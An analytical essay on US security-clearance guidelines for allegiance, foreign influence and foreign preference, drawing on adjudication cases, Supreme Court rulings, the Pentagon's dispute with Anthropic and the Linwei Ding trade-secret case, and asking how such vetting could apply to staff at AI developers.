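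SEAD 4 still cites Executive Order 10450 as one of its legal authorities, and clearance rules have continued to refer to loyalty. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 lists "loyalty to the United States" before honesty and sound judgment among the qualities it requires, as The Employment Law Group, a law firm, notes in its history of the clearance process. The U.S. Army's *Allegiance to the United States* reproduces the guideline of the 1990s, which began with the requirement that a person "must be of unquestioned allegiance".

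Later drafters changed the list of conditions considerably. The older text in the Code of Federal Regulations covered "involvement" in espionage or terrorism, and sympathy with people who advocated overthrowing a government by force or other unconstitutional means. A later version, quoted by ClearanceJobs, added support, training and advocacy. By 2017, sympathy with people who try to "influence" a government by illegal means was enough to raise a concern, even if those people had no plan to overthrow it.

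SEAD 4 narrowed one of the mitigating conditions. The older text covered people who had taken part only in the "lawful or humanitarian aspects" of an organization, while SEAD 4 requires the involvement to have been both humanitarian and legal. Someone who donated bandages to a violent group's hospital might meet both versions, but someone who only attended its lawful rallies would meet only the older one.

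Henderson (2019), a writer on security clearances, noted that the clause about placing another country's interests above those of the United States was added in 2017, and thought it belonged under Guideline C. He has a point, because every disqualifying condition in Guideline A involves violence or illegality, whereas this clause could apply to someone who merely thinks the United States should accept a trade agreement that favors Mexico. The clause appears only in the statement of concern, but an adjudicator could still cite it.

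### What the First Amendment limits

The Supreme Court responded to the anti-Communist laws of the Cold War by limiting the government's power to punish people for their associations. Eugene Robel, a machinist and open member of the Communist Party, had worked at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident. After the Secretary of Defense designated the yard a defense facility in 1962, prosecutors charged Robel under a law that made it a crime for members of certain Communist organizations to work at such facilities. He returned to his job immediately after his release from arrest, which suggests that the authorities did not consider him very dangerous.

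In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because it established "guilt by association alone". It applied equally to active and passive members, including those who did not know about the organization's unlawful aims, those who disagreed with them, and those whose jobs were not sensitive. On the issue of nonsensitive jobs, the Court quoted its earlier ruling in Cole's case.

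Guideline A avoids some of these faults. Ignorance of a group's aims is a mitigating condition, and so is brief membership out of curiosity. The guideline also applies only to people who need a clearance or hold a sensitive position. Someone who has no sympathy with a group's violence but stays a member for its social life is worse off, because they still have an association with the group.

An Ohio court sentenced a Ku Klux Klan leader to one to ten years in prison after he talked about possible revenge on the government at a filmed rally. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a state may not prohibit someone from advocating force or lawbreaking unless the speech is meant to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. An essay arguing that armed revolution will be necessary one day is therefore legal, but telling an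 armed crowd to storm the building across the street may be a crime.

Neither ruling settles whether that essay's author can have a clearance. Henderson wrote that abstract advocacy of violent overthrow is constitutionally protected, and that merely voicing opposition to the government is not a security concern, except for military personnel. Bigley was more cautious, writing in his ClearanceJobs article that officials might be able to deny a clearance even over speech the First Amendment would otherwise protect. He called this area of law unsettled.

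Bigley's view fits the cases better. Robel and the Klan leader faced prison, while an applicant who fails under Guideline A is only refused access. In *Robel*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the government can keep its secrets from people who would use them to harm the nation, and added in a footnote that the clearance rules for private industry were not before it. Mark Zaid's early success in 2025 does little to change this, because no agency had assessed him individually. If an adjudicator had weighed an applicant's sympathies, the applicant would still have to overcome *Egan*.

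The government's questionnaire is closer to the Court's rulings than Guideline A is. It asks whether applicants have knowingly belonged to an organization dedicated to overthrowing the government by force, and whether they have joined a group that uses violence to discourage others from exercising their rights, and did so "with the specific intent to further such action". Neither question covers sympathy, so an applicant can truthfully answer "no" to both and still have a problem under Guideline A.

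### A white supremacist officer and a QAnon sticker

Published decisions by DOHA judges under Guideline A are rare. ClearanceJobs' *Contractor Overcomes QAnon and Three-Percenter Concerns to Get Clearance* mentions only two for the year. Two cases about domestic extremism, decided four years apart, show how much the outcome depends on the link to violence.

*ISCR Case No. 16-03256* (Murphy, 2019) concerned a 43-year-old contractor employee who had been an officer of a white supremacist organization, which the decision calls Group X. As a teenager he had served ten months in jail for painting racist slurs and Nazi references on a Black church. In a sworn statement to a government investigator in 2000, he said that people of other races should not hold positions of power. He joined Group X soon afterwards, recruited for it and sat on its board from 2012. The group's website called the US government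 a "malignant monster".

The judge nevertheless decided the Guideline A allegation in the man's favor. Group X's language was inflammatory but vague, and the government had not shown that the organization specifically advocated sedition or overthrow, let alone had a plan. Evidence that members had committed violence might have changed the decision. The attack on the church would have met one of the disqualifying conditions, but the government had not listed it under Guideline A.

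The man lost his case under Guideline E (personal conduct). He admitted that he had waited until after his interview in 2000 to join Group X so that he would not have to mention it or lie about it. He also brought no witnesses or documents to show that he had changed. Murphy denied the clearance but noted that no rule specifically prohibits associating with such groups.

The other applicant, a 54-year-old contractor at an American base abroad, had done much less (Loughran, 2023, *ISCR Case No. 22-00849*). A week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a servicemember reported two stickers on the contractor's car. One had the Roman numeral III, a symbol of the "Three Percenters", after whom some militias are named. The other stood for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret circle of child abusers in power. He had bought them on eBay for $20 and $10. Investigators also found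 that he had followed QAnon sites on his work computer and emailed QAnon material to three colleagues.

Military criminal investigators concluded within two days that he was not a suspected insider threat. The local commander still barred him from US bases in the country for ten years. He lost his job, had to move back to the United States and estimated his losses at about $100,000.

Judge Loughran found no disqualifying condition in the Three Percenter sticker. The FBI had warned that the symbol alone was not evidence of militia membership, and the man believed it stood for patriotism. QAnon did raise a concern, because some of its followers had taken part in the Capitol attack. The judge did not think the man had ever meant to support violence, but held that his interest in QAnon had brought him "into association with those who did". The concern was mitigated because the man's interest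 was limited, he had misunderstood the movement and he wanted nothing more to do with it, so the judge granted the clearance.

A board member of a white supremacist group met none of the disqualifying conditions in Guideline A, while a man with a QAnon bumper sticker met two. These results are consistent if the question is whether the people someone associates with use or advocate violence. But belief also mattered in the QAnon case, which the man won partly because he said he had been misinformed. A colleague with the same sticker and clean record who still believed in QAnon would have had a harder time.

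Even a clearance denial under Guideline A is not an official finding of disloyalty, because Executive Order 10865 provides that a denial shall "in no sense be a determination as to the loyalty" of the applicant. A future employer may still take the denial to mean that the applicant was found disloyal.

### Loyalty to whom at an AI developer?

The First Amendment restrains governments, so the Constitution does not stop a private AI developer from asking its engineers what they think of QAnon. Some state laws protect employees' political activity, but in much of the country a company could run a stricter test of belief than the government can. It would also have a weaker justification, because the US government can say it is asking for loyalty to the country whose secrets it protects, while a company would first have to decide what its staff should be loyal to.

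If an AI developer required allegiance to the United States, it would have trouble with its foreign staff. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco may follow every security rule and like the United States very much, but she owes her allegiance to Canada and might have to lie to pass. The developer could drop this requirement and screen only for the negative indicators, such as support for terrorism or espionage against the United States, but then almost everyone would pass, including her.

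A test of loyalty to the United States would also miss some of the people a developer most needs to find. An American who copies model weights to start a company may be patriotic. An engineer who hands an unreleased model to a friend at a defense contractor, thinking that the developer is letting the country down, may be patriotic too and would probably do very well in an interview about allegiance. Somebody at the company would have to decide what American interests are, which in practice could mean judging colleagues who object to a military contract.

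Loyalty to the employer looks more natural, since the company owns the weights, but management can mistake a conscientious employee for a disloyal one. Someone who tells a regulator that a model failed its safety tests has damaged the company, perhaps badly. Even the government, which demands unquestionable loyalty, protects some disclosures. As Empower Oversight points out, federal law prohibits officials from using clearance decisions to retaliate against people who disclose lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to public safety. A company that tested loyalty to itself would need a similar exception, and would have to apply it to people who had just embarrassed its management.

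Such a test would also wrongly flag anyone thinking of joining a competitor, which at an AI developer may be a large part of the staff. It would miss people who do harm out of loyalty, such as a manager who switches off a safeguard because the chief executive wants to release a model on Friday, or who hides a theft to protect the company's reputation.

The remaining candidate is a specific duty not to copy or disclose the weights or disable their safeguards without authorization, and to report anyone who tries. A Canadian can accept this duty as fully as an American. An employee can report a failed safety test to a regulator without breaching this duty, as long as the report does not include the weights. The company can also look for breaches in access logs and in how a person treated a previous employer's code, so it has less need to ask about anyone's feelings.

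An AI developer applying these criteria could still end up judging opinions. If a researcher argues in public that all AI developers should publish their weights, a nervous security team might treat her as a future leaker, although she has only taken a position in a policy debate. *Brandenburg*'s distinction between advocacy and incitement is useful here, even though it does not bind a company. Arguing for open models in general is advocacy, while urging a colleague to upload a particular model tonight is incitement and a reason to cut off access. A harder case is a researcher who says she would release the weights herself if she ever thought the company had become dangerous. She hasn't breached anything, but she has told her employer when she would, and I don't think a security team could responsibly ignore that.

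No test can show that a person will keep a duty of this kind either. Someone who intends to break the promise will still sign it, and a first-time thief has no earlier thefts on record. The duty also does little to identify people who mean to keep their word but may not be able to. An engineer can honor it for years and still break it when the police in another country arrest her brother.

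## How the guidelines judge foreign influence

Guideline B (foreign influence) exists largely for people like the engineer whose brother is in a foreign jail. She has done nothing wrong, but somebody can now make her choose between helping him and protecting her employer's secrets.

The foreign influence guideline covers two separate concerns. Foreign contacts and interests can result in "divided allegiance", and they can expose a person to manipulation, inducement, pressure or coercion. An engineer who has put his savings into his cousin's chip company in Shenzhen, and badly wants it to succeed, may have divided allegiance. An engineer who fled China and hates its government, but whose mother still lives there, raises only the concern about pressure.

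Even a completely loyal person can fail because of such pressure. The pressure can be inducement as well as coercion, and the guideline covers both. An official who offers the mother a bed in a better hospital may get further than one who threatens to arrest her.

### The nine disqualifying conditions

Two of the conditions are about people close to the applicant. One covers contact of any kind with a relative, friend, colleague or other person who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad, if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. An American cousin teaching English in Beijing could count, because the person does not have to be a foreign citizen. The other covers sharing a home with someone who creates such a risk, whatever that person's citizenship.

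A separate condition covers conflicts of interest, where a person's wish to help someone abroad could clash with the duty to protect "classified or sensitive information or technology". A researcher who still advises her old institute in Tehran, and would like its students to have the tools she uses at work, has such a conflict even if nobody is pressuring her. This condition is easy to apply to an AI developer because it covers "technology", whether or not it is classified.

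Money and property abroad count if they are "substantial" and could create a heightened risk of foreign influence or a personal conflict of interest. The guideline sets no dollar threshold. A $120,000 apartment in Shanghai gives the Chinese government much more leverage over a junior technician than over someone with $5 million in company shares.

Failing to report a foreign association when the rules require it is disqualifying in itself. This is the only condition that does not depend on how risky the association is, so an applicant may create a problem by leaving a cousin off the form even if the cousin poses no risk.

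Three conditions concern foreign intelligence services:

- The person has an unauthorized association with a known or suspected agent, associate or employee of such a service.
- There are signs that a country's representatives or nationals are trying to make the person more vulnerable.
- Counterintelligence information indicates that giving this person access may carry an unacceptable risk.

The counterintelligence information may be classified, so an applicant may never see it in full. The last of the nine conditions is conduct, especially abroad, that leaves someone open to blackmail, such as buying drugs on a business trip to Moscow.

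### The six mitigating conditions

An applicant can reduce or remove these concerns in six ways:

- The relationship, the country and the foreign contact's activities make it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between a foreign interest and the United States.
- There is no conflict of interest, because the applicant feels little obligation to the foreign contact or has such "deep and longstanding" ties in the United States that they would put it first.
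- Contact is so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk.
- The contact is on US government business, or the head of the agency has approved it.
- The applicant has promptly reported contacts, requests and threats from abroad as the agency requires.
- The foreign money or property is too small or too routine to serve as leverage.

Under the condition about deep ties, a person's life in the United States can outweigh having family abroad. An adjudicator looks at how long the person has lived in the country and whether their spouse, children, home and career are there too. These ties are good evidence against divided allegiance but weaker evidence that the person would resist pressure, because someone with a house and three children in Ohio still loves her mother abroad, and the mother is no safer for it. The adjudicator therefore has to guess what the person would do if a relative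 were threatened.

### Heightened risk and the importance of the country

Most immigrants have relatives abroad, so the guideline would exclude nearly all of them if every relative counted equally. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, a DOHA decision of July 2, Harvey (2026) sets out how the Appeal Board has narrowed the test. A heightened risk is greater than the normal risk of having a family member living under a foreign government. Close ties abroad do not automatically disqualify an applicant, but a single relative can be enough. Judges presume that people care about their own and their spouse's immediate family, and an applicant who says otherwise has to show it.

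The result depends heavily on the country. Judges ask whether its government is authoritarian, whether it collects intelligence against the United States, whether terrorism is a serious problem there, and whether the applicant's relative works for the government or depends on it. They also look at its human rights record, since a government that ignores its own laws has more ways to hurt a family.

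An applicant with ties to a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. The Appeal Board may count any country as hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security, even without a war or the threat of one, and judges go by present conditions. In 2019 the board reversed a judge's favorable decision for a woman with family in Hong Kong. The judge had noted the city's long history as a British colony, but the board looked at who controls it now. It added that even a person of the highest character could be tempted to put relatives' well-being first.

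The government's burden is much lighter. It needs only "substantial evidence" of a disqualifying condition, which can be less than it would take to show that the condition more likely than not exists. If an applicant admits to having parents in China, Department Counsel has little left to prove.

### A mechanical engineer with parents in China

The applicant in Harvey's decision was a 44-year-old mechanical engineer working for a government contractor. He came to the United States from China as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate in 2010 and became a citizen in 2022, giving up his Chinese citizenship. His wife and three daughters are also U.S. citizens, and the couple own a home. His supervisor called him one of the company's top employees and said he had received one of its highest raises.

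The engineer's parents still live in China. His mother used to work at the front desk of a local hospital. His father, who has had a stroke, was a clerk at a government agency until he retired in 2007 because of a disability. The engineer called or texted them once or twice a week, mainly about health, food and family, and had visited China four times since 2018. He expected to inherit their apartment, worth perhaps $100,000 to $150,000, and planned to sell it.

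He applied in December 2024. Ten months later, DCSA sent him a statement of reasons with four allegations, one for each of his parents and parents-in-law, whom it described as citizens and residents of China. He replied that his parents-in-law, former farmers, were now permanent residents of the United States. They were living with his wife and daughters, and the judge decided both allegations about them in his favor.

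The remaining concern was the engineer's parents. Harvey found that his contact with them created a heightened risk and that his connections to China created a potential conflict of interest. The decision gives one example of possible pressure, which is that Chinese officials could stop the parents' pension or other state benefits if they receive any. It does not mention any official having approached the parents.

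| Mitigating condition | In the engineer's favor | The judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He is unlikely to have to choose | His parents are retired and do not discuss his work with him | China's spying and human rights violations make such a choice more likely |
| He has deep ties in the United States | Twenty years in the country, a family of citizens, a home and a career | The ties are strong but do not outweigh the risk |
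| Contact is casual and infrequent | They talk mostly about health and family | This earns some credit, but weekly contact with parents is neither casual nor infrequent |

It did not help the engineer that his parents may be unknown to the Chinese authorities, because the Appeal Board had ruled in February 2026 that a relative's obscurity is not a meaningful measure of the risk. Calling home less often would not have helped much either. In another case that month, an applicant's wife had reduced contact with her parents to improve his chances, but the board gave more weight to how often she used to call them.

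Harvey denied the clearance out of concern that the engineer's access to classified information could put his parents at risk, and that someone could then use that risk to coerce him. Nobody had alleged that the engineer would choose to help China, and Harvey wrote that the concern "does not relate to his loyalty or patriotism".

The decision follows the Appeal Board's rules closely, and it is hard to see what the engineer could have done differently. Only his parents-in-law's move to the United States clearly removed a concern, and his father, who is in poor health, may not be able to do the same. The evidence of danger was also almost entirely about China in general. The judge took notice of several pages of facts about the country, including its plans for Taiwan and the surveillance balloon that an American fighter shot down in 2023. Some of these facts are clearly relevant, such as China's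 practice of barring US citizens from leaving the country, but the balloon is very weak evidence about a retired hospital clerk.

### Applicants who won

Applicants with family in China can still receive a clearance. Matchinski (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 18-02408*, granted one to a man whose wife had relatives there. He was a lifelong resident and citizen of the United States, was not close to his wife's family and had shown that he could handle classified information properly. But in 2022 the same judge denied a clearance to another applicant with family ties to China through marriage, who had not "fully" mitigated the risk (Matchinski, 2022, in *ISCR Case No. 20-01188*).

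A better comparison for the engineer is a contractor employee who had his own family ties to China. In ISCR Case No. 14-00021, the Department of Defense (2014) granted him a clearance under the guidelines that preceded SEAD 4. He had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years and been a citizen since 1999. He had worked on classified projects for 15 years and had a record of "stringently protecting" their secrets. The judge concluded that he would resolve any conflict in favor of the United States.

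Those 15 years were probably important, because long residence alone may not be enough. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625*, Lynch (2018) denied a clearance to a man who had arrived from China in 1985 and been a citizen for two decades. He was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year. Newcomers to classified work are at a disadvantage here, because they can't build a record of protecting secrets until an agency trusts them with some.

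Ties to a friendlier place are usually but not always easier to mitigate. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01677*, Benson (2024) granted a clearance to a man with a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan and a foreign financial interest. But in February 2026, the Appeal Board reversed a judge's decision to clear another applicant with connections to Taiwan.

### The Pentagon's argument from numbers

DOHA judges decide about one person at a time, but in March 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon made an argument about an entire workforce. Anthropic had refused to drop its ban on using its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and Anthropic sued.

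Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, defended the designation in a court declaration dated March 17. Two days later, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Pentagon: Anthropic's foreign workforce poses security risks* that part of the declaration concerned the company's staff. Michael argued that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk because they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He viewed other major American AI companies more favorably, citing their leaders' conduct.

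Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. This is a reason for concern, since a Chinese citizen who refuses a request from an intelligence officer may be breaking the law at home. But the strength of that duty depends on the state's means of enforcing it. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco can ignore the law fairly safely if he has no family, property or plans in China, but not if he hopes to visit his parents there next spring.

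Adjudicators applying Guideline B look for those means of enforcement, whereas Michael's argument and the senators' count of Chinese nationals both depend on citizenship. Article 7 does not mention former citizens such as the mechanical engineer, but it still applies to his parents.

The number of foreign staff also does little to set Anthropic apart from other developers. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. Figures for individual companies are not public, but Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have all recruited heavily from this group. If foreign staff are a danger in themselves, that danger exists at every leading developer.

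Michael presumably gave the other companies credit to answer this objection, but a chief executive's good relations with the Pentagon do not protect an engineer's parents in Wuhan. Good leadership would matter if it led to better access controls or closer monitoring of staff, and a fair comparison would then have to examine those controls at each company.

The individual method is fairer than the declaration, but by less than it first appears. The mechanical engineer received four specific allegations, answered them and won on two. Nobody at Anthropic got a similar chance to explain who their relatives were. But once the judge established that the engineer's parents lived in China, the "very heavy burden" applied, and two decades of evidence about him as an individual did not meet it. A company that copied the Appeal Board's approach might reach much the same results as one that excluded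 everyone with close family in China.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the argument about its staff directly. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, says that the government targeted the company for its public statements and its positions in contract negotiations. The closest thing to an answer is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which says that before the dispute DCSA had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance. Such a clearance allows a company to support classified projects. It shows that the government had examined the company and found it acceptable, but it does not mean that officials had checked every employee.

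### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another, because the Pentagon used two different statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company on August 27, 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and failed to meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

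The court's reasoning did not depend on the argument about foreign staff. As the court described it, the four-page memorandum behind the designation dealt with tampering, contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. The court also noted that Michael had warned in his March 17 declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation, but did not repeat this in his next declaration a week later. In the court's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

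The D.C. Circuit considered the other designation, which Michael's colleagues had defended mainly on grounds of trust. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" and the prospect of new restrictions, while Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Her colleagues disagreed, and on September 25 the court rejected Anthropic's challenge. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

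The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves that designation in force, but an AI developer cannot tell from the ruling which of its engineers to worry about. The developer would need the kind of facts that came up in the mechanical engineer's case.

### What an employer can learn from disclosures

A private employer could have gathered most of those facts. The engineer himself supplied the details about his parents, their old jobs, their apartment and his weekly calls. The facts about China were the kind that judges accept because they are well known or come from government reports. An AI developer could ask staff in sensitive roles similar questions and read similar reports, subject to privacy and national-origin discrimination laws.

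| Part of Guideline B | What an employee can disclose | What requires knowledge of foreign intelligence activity |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends and housemates | Where they live, what they do and how often they are in touch | Whether an intelligence service has approached them or employs them |
| Conflicts of interest | Outside jobs, advisory roles and promises to former colleagues | Whether a foreign institute secretly works for an intelligence service |
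| Money and property | Accounts, investments, homes and expected inheritances | Whether an intelligence service is behind a business partner or payment |
| Failure to report | Late corrections and the reasons for them | Contacts that the employee has kept secret |
| Intelligence contacts | Odd requests, threats and sudden offers of paid consulting | Who was behind them, and whether others received the same offer |
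| The country | Which countries the employee has ties to | Which companies and teams its intelligence services are targeting now |

Disclosures can also support most of the mitigating conditions. An employee can show that her family lives in the United States, that her foreign savings are small or that she has not spoken to an uncle for nine years. A company could require staff to report foreign contacts and give them credit for doing so, as the guideline does. A company has no equivalent of the condition for contacts on government business, although it could approve a conference trip or a research collaboration in advance.

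An employer that relies only on disclosures will learn a lot about honest employees but little about someone who already works for a foreign service and leaves the important contact off the form. It will also tend to give too much weight to the country involved, because that is the part of the risk it can look up. An agency with counterintelligence files may be able to tell that a foreign service is interested in one engineer's family but not another's, while a company knows only that both engineers have parents in the same city.

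Suppose an engineer tells his company that two men visited his parents in Chengdu and asked what he works on. He has done what the company would want. The company can thank him, temporarily restrict his access and call the FBI, but it cannot find out for itself whether the men were intelligence officers or clerks updating a residence register.

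## How the guidelines judge foreign preference

Under Guideline C (foreign preference), adjudicators ask what a person has done in another country's favor, whereas under Guideline B (foreign influence) they mostly ask what ties the person has abroad and who could exploit them. They worry that someone who favors another country may pass it information or make decisions that harm the United States. The engineer whose parents had visitors in Chengdu raises no concern under Guideline C, because he has done nothing for China.

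A person can fail under the foreign influence guideline and have no problem under foreign preference, or the reverse. The mechanical engineer who lost his case in July 2026 had given up his Chinese citizenship, and all four allegations against him were about relatives. The reverse case would be an American who has no family or property abroad that could be used to pressure her, but who takes a desk job at a foreign defense ministry.

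Guideline C should be the fairest of the three criteria because it concerns things applicants can choose, such as their jobs, rather than things they can't, such as where their relatives live. For years it was not very fair, because the conduct that counted against applicants included many ordinary activities.

### Foreign passports before and after 2017

Under the 2005 guidelines, a naturalized citizen could lose a clearance for exercising "any right, privilege or obligation of foreign citizenship", which included using a foreign passport or voting abroad. Henderson explained on ClearanceJobs that the country made no difference, so keeping a Canadian passport caused the same problem as keeping a Russian one. No mitigating condition helped an applicant who refused to give up a foreign passport.

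The passport rule came from an August 2000 Defense Department policy known as the Money Memorandum. Henderson reports that DOHA had 11 cases involving dual citizenship in 1998 and 272 in 2008. In 2018, the year after the rule ended, DOHA had 41 foreign preference cases of any kind. Most of the earlier cases therefore seem to have resulted from the rule rather than from a change in how applicants behaved.

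Some of the results were harsh. Bigley pointed out on ClearanceJobs that countries such as Colombia, Brazil and Israel require their citizens to enter and leave on those countries' passports, even if they hold another. A clearance holder born in Colombia who had surrendered their Colombian passport might be unable to visit a dying parent there.

The intelligence agencies already had a more flexible rule, so a dual citizen could in theory qualify for access to some of the most closely held secrets but not for an ordinary clearance. These agencies argued that renouncing a citizenship or canceling a passport draws a foreign government's attention to a person who handles secrets. This is a strong argument, because the old rule in effect made applicants identify themselves to the government they were supposed to keep at a distance. Henderson still advises applicants to state on the form that they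 are willing to renounce their foreign citizenship, but not to renounce it unless a security official tells them to.

In 2017 the Security Executive Agent extended the more flexible approach to all agencies. Dual citizenship no longer disqualifies someone "without an objective showing" of conflict with US national interests or "attempt at concealment". The same rule covers using the rights of a foreign citizenship or applying for one. A clearance holder may now keep a foreign passport and travel on it abroad, but must report it and use a US passport to enter and leave the United States. Bigley warned that heavy use of the foreign passport could still suggest a preference, especially if the person also votes abroad or the country is high-risk.

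### What can still disqualify an applicant

Guideline C has six disqualifying conditions:

| Disqualifying condition | What can reduce the concern |
|---|---|
| Applying for or acquiring another citizenship | The citizenship does not conflict with US national security interests, or the person is willing to renounce it |
| Failing to report a foreign passport or identity card when required | A prompt correction before anyone confronts the person, which counts under Guideline E (personal conduct) |
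| Failing to use a US passport to enter or leave the United States | The use of the foreign passport presents no national security concern |
| Foreign activities, such as working for another government or its military, or serving any foreign interest in a way that conflicts with US national security | US law authorized the job or service, or the agency head approved the activity beforehand |
| Using foreign citizenship to protect money or a business abroad in violation of US law | Nothing specific |
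| An act of expatriation, such as declaring an intent to renounce US citizenship | Nothing specific |

Other mitigating conditions apply to people who are dual citizens only because of their parents or birthplace, and to people who exercised rights of foreign citizenship before they became US citizens.

Applying for another citizenship is still on the list of conditions, which is odd because under the statement of concern doing so is not disqualifying by itself. An American who claims an Irish passport through her grandmother meets the condition. An adjudicator who reads the list together with the statement should then look for a conflict or concealment, and move on if there is neither. An applicant who reads only the list could easily conclude that she will lose the job because of the passport.

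Henderson considers the last two conditions impossible to mitigate. He may be overstating this, because he also notes that the nine general factors apply to every case. A man who told a consulate at 19 that he wanted to give up his US citizenship, but never followed through, could still cite his age at the time and the years since.

Henderson is more persuasive about a mitigating condition added in 2017, which applies when the "foreign preference, if detected," involves a country that poses little risk. Taken literally, it would let an applicant prefer Australia to the United States and still receive a clearance. Henderson doubts any agency would accept this and suggests the drafters should have written "foreign involvement" instead.

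Conflict and concealment now do most of the work in Guideline C. A case at Google shows why they matter more than passports.

### Linwei Ding's two jobs

Senators Banks and Grassley cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in their letters of April 2026. Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. As a Chinese citizen with a green card, he could not have held an ordinary clearance, so no adjudicator reviewed his case.

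On May 21, 2022, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He continued until May 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They totaled 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

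In June 2022, three weeks after the first upload, the Beijing startup Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. He accepted, according to The Wire China, and that October began a five-month stay in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he was running his own startup, Zhisuan, which he pitched at an investor conference in Beijing that November. He did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement banned outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

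Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files while he was in China. A Google investigator called him on December 8 and asked whether he was leaving the company. Ding said he wasn't and that he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's confidential information, and the investigator closed the case.

Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, searched his network history and only then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

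| Date | Fact | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploads of more than 1,000 confidential files | Technical monitoring |
| June 2022 | Offer from Rongshu at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock | Duty to disclose outside work |
| From December 2022 | Investor meetings for Rongshu | Duty to disclose outside work |
| By May 2023 | Founder and chief executive of Zhisuan | Duty to disclose outside work |
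| November 2023 | Sale of 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment | Duty to disclose outside work, if it includes company shares |
| December 2023 | Application to a Chinese government talent program in Shanghai | Duty to disclose outside work, if it includes applications |
| December 2023 | A colleague scanned his badge in California while he was in China | Technical monitoring |

A truthful report on the day of the Rongshu offer would have come too late for the first 129 files, but it could have prevented most of the later uploads. Ding was not going to make such a report. Prosecutors said he had set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president so that he could act as his own reference, and someone who does that will also lie on a disclosure form.

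Google's monitoring also did poorly. Ding pasted text into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which removed the labels that Google's software looked for. A security employee testified about this at the trial, and Google's witnesses said the company's tools record about six million uploads and downloads a day. Google had a system for spotting an employee who badges in at one place and logs on from another, but still missed the mismatch.

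Google's logs contained evidence of the uploads the whole time, but investigators had a reason to look only after they learned about Ding's outside job. The startup incubator that ran the conference had already published his biography and a summary of his business in November, about two weeks before he told the investigator that he had no other job. A search for his name in Chinese might have exposed the lie.

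### A theft without a proven state

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024 and by February 2025 had expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

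On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding had cited Chinese industrial policy to investors and written in his talent program application that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But most of this came in late 2023, and at a hearing in June the judge had said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that September or October.

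The seven theft convictions stand. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

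An adjudicator would not have needed the link to the state that was missing in Ding's case. The condition about foreign government employment would not have covered his jobs, because both startups were private. But Guideline C also covers service to any foreign "person, group, organization, or government" that conflicts with US national security interests, and an adjudicator would not have to prove such service beyond a reasonable doubt.

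Google had even less need to know whether Ding hoped to please officials in Beijing or just to get rich. Either way, he was building a business on its technology while on its payroll, and he had hidden this from the company.

### Employees with no US citizenship to betray

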